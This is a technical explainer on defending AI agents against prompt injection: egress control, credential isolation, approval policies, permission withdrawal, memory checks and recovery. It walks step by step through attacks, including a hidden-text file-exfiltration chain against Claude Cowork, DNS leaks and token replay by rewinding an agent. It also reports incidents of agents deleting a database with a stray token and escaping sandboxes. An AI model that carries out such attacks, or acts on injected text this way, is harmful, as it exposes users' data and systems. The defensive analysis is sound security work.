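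### The approved domain

Claude Cowork already had egress control when an outside report showed how to steal files from it. Its virtual machine could contact only an approved list of domains, which had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's own API. The security company PromptArmor published a demonstration two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* gives the steps:

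1. **The folder.** The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property records.
2. **The document.** The user uploads a Word file from the internet that claims to be a skill for analysing such records. It contains an injection in tiny white text on a white background.
3. **The request.** The user asks Cowork to analyse the records with the skill, which brings the hidden text into the model's context.
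4. **The upload.** Following the injection, Claude sends the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage service. The request uses an API key that the attacker included in the hidden text.
5. **The collection.** The egress proxy recognises the domain and lets the request through. The file arrives in the attacker's own Anthropic account.

The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial details and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model. It says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the underlying flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

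Anthropic's account of the case describes the same method but doesn't name whoever reported it. The company had treated its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as allowing every function that a program can reach through that domain. Approving api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could query a model had also allowed uploads to anybody's Anthropic account. Similarly, if an operator approves a code-hosting site for downloads, an attacker can use it to publish stolen files.

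To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though they go to an approved domain. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix covers only this API, and an operator would need a similar rule for any other approved domain where strangers can hold accounts.

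### What egress control costs

NVIDIA's security testers consider egress control mandatory because it also stops an attacker from controlling the machine remotely. They recommend a short list of approved destinations and restrictions on DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses. Without those restrictions, an agent could leak a password by looking up a name that contains it, such as "password.example.com", if the attacker runs the server that answers for that domain. The lookup delivers the password even if the agent never connects to the site.

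A short list is practical for an agent that works on one program with known dependencies, but much less so for one that researches unfamiliar subjects on the web. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that every new integration means another change to the list. He suggests tying each secret to the service that should receive it, then blocking or reporting any attempt to send it elsewhere. He also recommends alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. These alerts can reveal the theft of a database, but a stolen key is too small to trigger the upload alert.

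Because agents have escaped sandboxes in several cases that McKerchar mentions, operators also need to protect the host and the other machines around it.

### Credentials outside the machine

An injected instruction can't make an agent read credentials that its machine can't access. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, which the agent's virtual machine can't open. The virtual machine instead receives a token with fewer permissions for that session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login.

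An agent may still need a service that requires a key. A proxy outside the machine can add the key to the request, but the agent still chooses where the request goes. If the proxy adds the key to requests for any destination, an injected agent can leak the key by sending a request to the attacker's server.

McKerchar proposes a stricter design that he calls a sealed tool. The agent can only choose a named function, such as listing firewall rules, and fill in its parameters. A separate program holds the key, contacts a fixed address and returns the result. The agent therefore can't have the key sent to another address, but somebody has to define a tool for each function, and the agent can't explore a service on its own. McKerchar found no single project that supplies the complete design, and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services.

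Neither design stops an attacker from misusing the agent's legitimate functions. In the theft from Grok's wallet, the injection led Grok to request a transfer from Bankr, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key. A payment tool therefore needs its own limits, such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted recipients.

### Read-only access

An agent that can't write to a production system can't damage it directly. Anthropic says this makes an agent with read-only access to a database suitable for many more uses than one that can change live data. With read-only access, an operations agent like SocialNet's could still investigate errors, but somebody else would have to fix them.

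Read-only access doesn't protect confidentiality, since the theft from Cowork didn't require changing any of the user's files. An operator also shouldn't rely on enforcing it by checking that a database query begins with SELECT. Such a query normally only retrieves records, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that it can call functions with other effects. The operator should instead give the agent a database account that has no permission to make changes.

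### Approval for irreversible actions

Approval works only if the person pays attention, and Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting may stop an agent that is visibly going in the wrong direction, but it is little help against a theft that finishes before anyone reads the command.

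Waghmare and Sufi suggest deciding when to ask according to how hard an action is to reverse.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or work within an agreed budget |
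| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or has no clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Researchers tested a version of this policy on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. The policy requires approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. Once the agent has read something, the policy also reclassifies as R4 any action that could send data out. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that required approval before every write would have paused 18. The other 11 were all caught because the policy treats web page requests as a possible way to leak data.

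The policy would also have requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. Asking before every write would have produced almost as many requests (1,895), so the extra protection would have added few, but the total is high enough to make users careless. We can't tell from the recordings how users would have responded, and requesting approval doesn't prevent harm if the user approves the action.

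McKerchar recommends requiring approval only for rare, irreversible actions and tying each approval to one request with a passkey, a login key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. This prevents the agent from forging an approval or reusing an old one. NVIDIA likewise rejects designs in which allowing an action once also allows it in future. These measures can confirm that a person approved a particular action, but not that they understood it.

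Software can take over some of the checking. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide which commands need a person's approval. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it misses the rest, Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not instead of one. An operator can also hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue while other software checks them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which such a queue reduced irreversible mistakes.

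### Authority that outlasts its task

The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the company's founder, who says the token was created to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete stored data. The token had far more authority than its purpose required, and it was still valid when the agent found it. Cline's publishing tokens had similar faults.

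Limiting a token to one purpose and a few minutes reduces both risks, but a task can have several steps that need different permissions. The title of *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) refers to a temporary permission that remains available after the step that justified it. The paper proposes PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws each permission when the step that needed it ends.

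In PORTICO, the operator writes a contract before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never do and what ends each temporary permission. In one example, an agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program starts with one source file and the related tests, then finds that it needs a second source file.

The agent requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against the contract. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of action and that period. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and refuses any later attempt to use it. The model can't extend its access by generating text that says the file is still needed. The signal that ends the permission also has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO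 started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the relevant step had ended. PORTICO refused every time, the other version allowed it every time, and both completed the task. In six other cases, a model received an injected instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter version-control data or contact a network address. All six attempts succeeded against the version without withdrawal, and none succeeded against PORTICO. These results confirm that withdrawal works as intended, but they don't show how many real attacks it would prevent, because each test was designed around an attempt to reuse an old permission.

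The restrictions also prevented some legitimate work. In a set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. In tests on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and sometimes the model didn't request it again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. A mistake in a contract can also give the agent too much access, because PORTICO enforces contracts as written.

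PORTICO can't stop an attacker who uses a permission while the agent still needs it, and it controls only the tools that run through it. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also give it back a permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains a manager's approval for an agent to delete one customer's data. The approval is a token meant for a single use. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the token, then tells it to delete another customer's data. In both trials where the server checked only that the token was genuine, it accepted the token again. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

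## Keeping useful state and recovering from a compromise

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks must relearn a project's conventions each time and may repeat work it has already finished. Most operators will therefore let some state pass from one disposable machine to the next. An attacker's text can be carried over with that state, so operators need a way to check state before saving it and to repair it if the check misses something.

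### A checked export

In a checked export, the agent can't write to lasting storage directly. A program outside the machine decides what to save.

1. **Copy.** The platform gives the new machine a temporary copy of the project files and memory. The agent edits this copy, and the originals stay unchanged.
2. **Compare.** When the task ends, the program compares the copy with the originals and lists everything the agent added, changed or deleted.
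3. **Trace.** The program records where each new piece of text came from, such as the user's request, a company file or a web page. The harness or the platform has to keep this record, because an injected agent could give a false source.
4. **Separate.** The program rejects changes to instruction files, hooks and tool-server settings, or holds them until a person has reviewed them.
5. **Save.** The program stores the rest as data, with its source attached. A later session can look it up, but the harness doesn't load it as standing guidance.

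The platform then destroys the machine. The fourth step is the easiest to enforce, because the operator usually knows which files the harness treats as instructions. It is less strict than NVIDIA's rule that an agent should never change such files, because it allows useful changes after review.

The last step gives weaker protection. A model may obey text that the harness has labelled as data, and a false fact can do harm without containing any instruction. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. An agent reviews the PDF in May and saves the procedure as the supplier's preference, without the expiry date. In July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. If the saved entry had included its source and expiry date, the harness could have removed it in time, or a reviewer could have questioned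 it.

### Tracing where text came from

A text's provenance is the record of where it came from. An exact copy is easy to trace, but agents often summarise what they read, and a summary is harder to trace because it may share no sentence with the original.

One solution is to trace only the values that matter most, such as a payment address or the destination of a message. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that monitors an agent from outside its virtual machine. The system checks whether a value matches one from a trusted source, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. If the agent has rewritten the value in any other way, the match fails. The check also can't distinguish a trusted value from an identical one that an attacker supplied.

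A coarser method gives everything the agent writes the lowest trust level of anything it has read so far:

*L*(*w*) = min{*L*(*r*₁), …, *L*(*r*ₙ)}

where *w* is the new text, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the items the agent read before writing it, and *L* is the trust level. KAIROS applies this rule to saved files, so untrusted text can't become trusted when a later session reloads it. But Hempel and colleagues don't apply it to all of the agent's actions, because almost every action after the first untrusted page would then need a separate decision.

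### How DASGuard checks a write

DASGuard, the defence that Tan and colleagues tested on ClawTrojan, checks each write as the agent makes it. Their release-report attack illustrates the defence's three stages. One planted rule requires a diagnostic block in every report, and another defines that block as text from a private file. Suppose the agent reads the first rule in a tool result and is about to save it in memory with ordinary project notes.

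1. **Detect.** DASGuard applies the edit to a temporary copy and scans only the changed passages. It checks whether a passage could control the agent and whether the agent is saving it somewhere sensitive, such as memory, a policy file or a skill.
2. **Attribute.** It looks up the source of the passage and checks whether the user or the system's own instructions clearly authorise it. The user asked for a report but not for a rule about future reports, so the rule is unauthorised.
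3. **Sanitise.** It removes the rule and saves the rest of the notes. If a passage is less clearly harmful, DASGuard can quote it as somebody's claim or mark it as unverified.

In the first stage, each passage *s* receives a score:

*D*(*s*) = max{*R*(*s*), *E*(*s*), *M*(*s*)}

*R* measures how closely the text matches fixed rules, *E* how similar its meaning is to known examples of controlling text, and *M* how much it overlaps with passages DASGuard has already flagged. The score is the highest of the three, so one strong signal is enough to make it high. *M* also helps DASGuard connect parts of an attack that arrive in different steps.

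DASGuard can edit a file before saving it. It blocks unauthorised outside actions completely, because it can't repair a message after the agent has sent it. It can also block a change to instructions or policy instead of editing it.

With GPT-5.4, DASGuard reduced the success rate of malicious steps from 95.5% to 15.8%. The share of attack samples in which every malicious step succeeded fell from 89.1% to 5.9%. Most of this protection came from the source labels, since 92.7% of malicious steps succeeded without them. Removing the record of earlier findings raised the rate only to 20.1%. DASGuard was least effective against attacks that falsified documents, where 29.0% of malicious steps still succeeded.

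These rates leave out steps in which DASGuard stopped the main harm but left unsafe text behind. This scoring is generous for a defence against persistence, because that text could take effect in a later session.

DASGuard also raised more false alarms than any other defence in the comparison. Its false positive rate was 13.0%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.4 without a defence, and it blocked legitimate work in 6.5% of steps. The clean set had only 23 samples with 92 steps, so these rates correspond to about 12 and 6 steps. Even if the steps were independent, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. The set also included harmless tasks chosen because they looked suspicious, so ordinary work may cause fewer false alarms. At a rate of 13%, however, a task with ten independent steps would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

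Tan and colleagues report a latency of 31.0 seconds with DASGuard and 43.0 seconds without it, but they measured this on attacks, so the timings don't show how much DASGuard slows down normal work. Blocking an attack probably ends some runs early, which would hide the time spent on checking. Tan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to DASGuard, and they leave to future work how to recover after an unsafe write has been saved.

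### Delaying effects until the evidence is in

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or are all cancelled. Several research systems apply this idea to agents. The simplest is Yan's prototype, which undoes only commands that fail.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and its outgoing messages in a queue. It also records which results the agent used to produce each message or file. Before anything takes effect, it checks the path from the logs to Slack and can cancel the whole task.

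Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows that its developers built. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five only after the action had taken effect. The developers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result doesn't show how it would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

In tests, Cordon completely undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Resetting the project with Git left a median of 73 differences, mainly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding a command to delete those files let the agent continue in 12 of the 15 trials, but it didn't repair changed file permissions.

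KAIROS checks actions at the boundary of a microVM, so it also covers scripts that the agent writes and runs. Its policy can allow an action, refuse it or postpone the decision. In one example, an agent follows an online guide and installs a Git hook that runs before each commit. The policy can't determine whether the hook is legitimate, so KAIROS keeps it in a temporary layer while the agent continues. When the agent makes a commit, the hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. KAIROS blocks the request, and the separate language model that decides postponed cases then rejects the hook.

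| Design | What it delays or undoes | What triggers a rollback or refusal | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's prototype | Undoes changes to the project folder | A command reports an error | 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69 for one installation |
| Cordon | Delays file changes and outside actions requested through its tools | A check of the whole task fails | Average task time of 31.35 seconds with approvals, or 23.64 when it rejected risky actions, compared with 25.55 without Cordon |
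| KAIROS | Delays file changes and some network requests at the virtual machine's boundary | The policy, or a model or person who reviews postponed actions, refuses | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation, 1.15 per request and 17.7% more tokens |

Cordon was faster when it rejected risky actions, because those tasks ended early. All the timed tasks were risky, so the timings don't measure how much it slows ordinary work. The agent solved about as many harmless benchmark tasks with Cordon as without it.

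On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4.1, an older model, from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without KAIROS. When Hempel and colleagues set KAIROS to refuse every uncertain action instead of postponing it, the agent completed only 42.7%, so postponing preserved much of the agent's usefulness. Attacks adapted to KAIROS succeeded in 8.8% of cases against GPT-4o mini, often when the user had told the agent to follow a document. In those cases, the reviewing model treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own.

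The benchmark tools exist only in software, so Hempel and colleagues ran these tests through an adapter rather than the microVM, and measured the microVM's delays separately. KAIROS also doesn't remove anything from the agent's context. After refusing an action, it has to tell the agent that the action never happened, or the agent may continue as if it had.

Delaying a decision helps only if the attack becomes detectable before the decision is made. KAIROS has to decide about any remaining changes when the task ends, and a hook designed to wait for the next session would have done nothing suspicious by then. An operator can add a rule that forbids new hooks, so that the decision doesn't depend on what they do.

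None of these designs can recall a message after it is released. For some actions, Yan proposes a compensating action, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent should not have started. Cordon gives each outgoing action an identifying key and, after a crash, repeats an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This should prevent the duplicate payments that Zheng and colleagues produced by restoring an agent.

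### The order of recovery

If an attack gets past these checks, the order of the response matters, because one step can destroy information or access that another needs.

1. **Isolate the machine.** The operator cuts its network connections but leaves it running, and stops retries and scheduled tasks that could expose another agent to the same text.
2. **Preserve evidence.** The operator copies the disk, working memory, context and logs. Switching the machine off first would erase any program that existed only in memory.
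3. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels every credential the agent could reach and tests that the old ones no longer work, a check that would have exposed Cline's failed revocation.
4. **Destroy the machine.** The operator also destroys any other machine that started from a snapshot of it.
5. **Restore earlier state.** The operator loads files and memory from before the injection.
6. **Remove what came from the injection.** This applies to any later work the operator wants to keep, and to copies in other systems.
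7. **Fix the source.** The operator removes or filters the poisoned text before an agent reads it again.

The operator needs to isolate the machine before revoking its credentials, because some versions of the Miasma worm delete the user's files when a stolen token stops working. Isolation doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key elsewhere, so if copying the evidence would take more than a few minutes, the operator should revoke the credentials while copying it. A replacement machine started before the old credentials are revoked might use keys the attacker also holds.

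### Why the newest snapshot may be poisoned

After an injection, the newest snapshot may be one of the worst to restore, although operators normally choose it because it preserves the most work. If the platform saves a snapshot every *d* days and operators discover the injection *T* days after it entered, about *T*/*d* snapshots contain it. With daily snapshots and a delay of 20 days, that is about 20 snapshots, so a platform that keeps only the last seven would have no clean one left.

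The operator needs to keep snapshots for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. Logs of what the agent read can help establish when the injected text first appeared. This may be long before the agent first misbehaved, since stored text may have no effect until the agent is given a suitable task.

Files and memory also have to come from the same point in time. Restoring only the files would leave a false memory that could lead the agent to damage them again. The harness in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves both in each checkpoint. It also filters incoming text, checks proposed actions and limits the agent's tools. A model reviews uncertain actions, and if it attributes one to an injection, the harness restores the latest checkpoint and withdraws the most dangerous tools. The harness returns them gradually after a period of safe behaviour.

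The latest checkpoint, like the newest snapshot, may already contain the injection. Suppose an injection enters the agent's memory at step 12, the harness saves a checkpoint at step 15, and the reviewing model detects the attack at step 18. Restoring the step 15 checkpoint would also restore the injected text.

Lin and colleagues tested SAFEHARNESS on 200 tasks with five kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates, as percentages, for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode.

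| Type of agent | No defence | Safety instructions only | SAFEHARNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2 | 38.7 | 26.4 |
| Agent with a second agent as critic | 39.4 | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| Agent that saves and reuses skills | 60.9 | 53.0 | 38.0 |

Across all three types and both of the model's modes, the attack success rate fell by about 42% relative to no defence. Safety instructions alone achieved roughly a third to a half of the reduction in the table. The full system also reduced how often the agent with a critic gave a meaningful response, from 86.5% of tasks to 77.9%.

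SAFEHARNESS did much worse against false history, and the agent with saved skills still behaved unsafely in about 56% of those tests. The attack placed the false history in the context at the start of each task, so no checkpoint from the same task could have been clean. Lin and colleagues simulated the tools, and their main results support the combined system but don't show how much restoring checkpoints contributes.

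### Removing what came from the injection

Restoring a snapshot from 20 days ago also discards 20 days of legitimate work. The alternative is to remove only the false text and whatever the agent produced from it, which is difficult to do completely.

Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this kind of repair with OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, using four memory systems and three models, including GPT-5.5. After false content had entered memory, they gave the agent a general request that did not identify the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised the false content while keeping every legitimate memory they needed in only 56.1% of cases, so an operator can't rely on an agent to clean its own memory unchecked.

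Source labels make removal more reliable. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, records the source of each entry. In a comparison of seven recovery methods, deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing, because the false entries looked like ordinary facts. When a trusted entry contained both a planted instruction and a true fact, no automatic method could remove the instruction without losing the fact. The format's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

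Deleting the false entries may not correct the agent's work. In a case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent recorded the wrong name for a button on a web page. It then saved a general statement based on that observation and an answer based on the statement. Several repair methods deleted all three memories, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. The successful method also repeated the affected steps and looked at the page again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleting the original record can leave summaries, plans and cached state in place.

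A record of dependencies shows how far the repair has to go. Write *a* → *b* if the agent used *a* to produce *b*, and *a* →* *b* if a chain of such steps connects them. Cordon uses these links to trace a message back to everything that influenced it. After an injection *x*, an operator can follow them in the other direction:

*A*(*x*) = {*y* : *x* →* *y*}

The set *A*(*x*) contains everything the operator has to delete, repeat or check. It can include project files and messages as well as memory.

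A model may use any part of its context, so a complete record might link the injection to everything the agent wrote afterwards. A cautious operator can discard all the state that a session saved after reading the poisoned text, then restore individual pieces once somebody has checked them. If each session handles only one task, this should lose much less work than restoring a snapshot from weeks earlier. The operator also has to discard and check what later sessions saved after loading any of that state.

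### Evidence that disappears with the machine

Destroying a machine removes the attacker's program, but also the files and working memory that could show what the program did. A machine that exists for ten minutes may be destroyed before anyone suspects an attack.

Isolation can also hide an attack while it is happening. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine that appears to corporate customers' security software as a single hypervisor process, whatever the agent is doing. This is a particular problem for companies that must monitor their computers to comply with security rules. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these are only a partial remedy because a theft can be complete before anyone reads them.

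The usual answer is to send logs to separate storage during the session, where the agent can add records but can't change or delete them. The logs should identify the image and include the agent's commands and file changes, the addresses it contacted and the text it read. Without that text, a theft can look like any other authorised request.

Logs collected in any one place are incomplete. A harness can record the text and tool calls but may not record what a script does after it starts. A monitor outside the machine, like the one in KAIROS, records the script's file changes and network requests but not the tool call that caused them. An operator needs both records, preferably with synchronized timestamps. The program that collects them should run outside the agent's machine, because an attacker who controls that machine could switch off a collector running on it.

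Even complete logs don't preserve a program that existed only in working memory. The platform can preserve some of what the logs miss by keeping each machine's writable layer for a while after destroying the machine. Because the image is fixed, this layer contains every change to the system disk. If 1,000 tasks a day each leave a layer of 200 MB, keeping them for a week takes 1.4 TB. Copies of working memory would take more space, so an operator might save those only after an alarm.

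Logs and saved layers can contain passwords and customer data, so keeping them gives up some of the privacy that disposable machines provide. The operator has to restrict access to them and delete them on schedule. A platform should start a machine from a saved layer only in an isolated investigation, because the layer may contain the attacker's program.

Using an agent to investigate the compromise is also risky, because the logs contain the original injection and the agent could obey it. After Anthropic's staff realised that some of the company's own agents could read the malicious prompt on Slack, they added a canary, a distinctive piece of text whose only purpose is to reveal when something has copied or used it, to the discussion. The canary could alert staff that an agent had picked up the thread, but it couldn't stop the agent from obeying the prompt.

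An operator can keep known injections in storage that ordinary agents can't read. An agent that helps with the investigation should have its own disposable machine, with read-only access to the logs and no access to outside addresses. Its report may still be wrong, since injected text spoiled most of the security summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, so a person should check the original records before deciding which snapshot is clean.
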